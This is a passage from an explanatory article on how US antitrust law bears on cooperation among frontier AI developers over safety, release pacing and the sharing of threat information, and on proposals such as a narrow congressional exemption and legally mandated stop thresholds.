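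Current and former antitrust officials thought the companies didn't need an exemption for ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Antitrust agencies could also issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. That would still leave open whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop their products.

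An exemption for pacing could enable harmful agreements. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that developers who evaluated one another's models might agree to make the evaluations lenient. Companies that may lawfully discuss release dates can also more easily reach an understanding about prices. A pact would also bind only the developers who signed it. If A and B signed and a third developer refused, the third would keep racing while they were careful. Amodei himself wrote that regulating all American frontier companies was the most effective method because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

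Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a much narrower exemption. It would let developers share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would help developers warn one another about a dangerous model but would not let them agree to delay one.

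Felstead would prefer that Congress order developers to stop when a model passes a specified danger threshold. A company that obeys a law has not conspired with its competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Outsiders would also have a say in the terms, unlike in a private pact. For instance, a legislature could insist on the ceiling that lets followers catch up, which leaders negotiating among themselves would have little reason to include.
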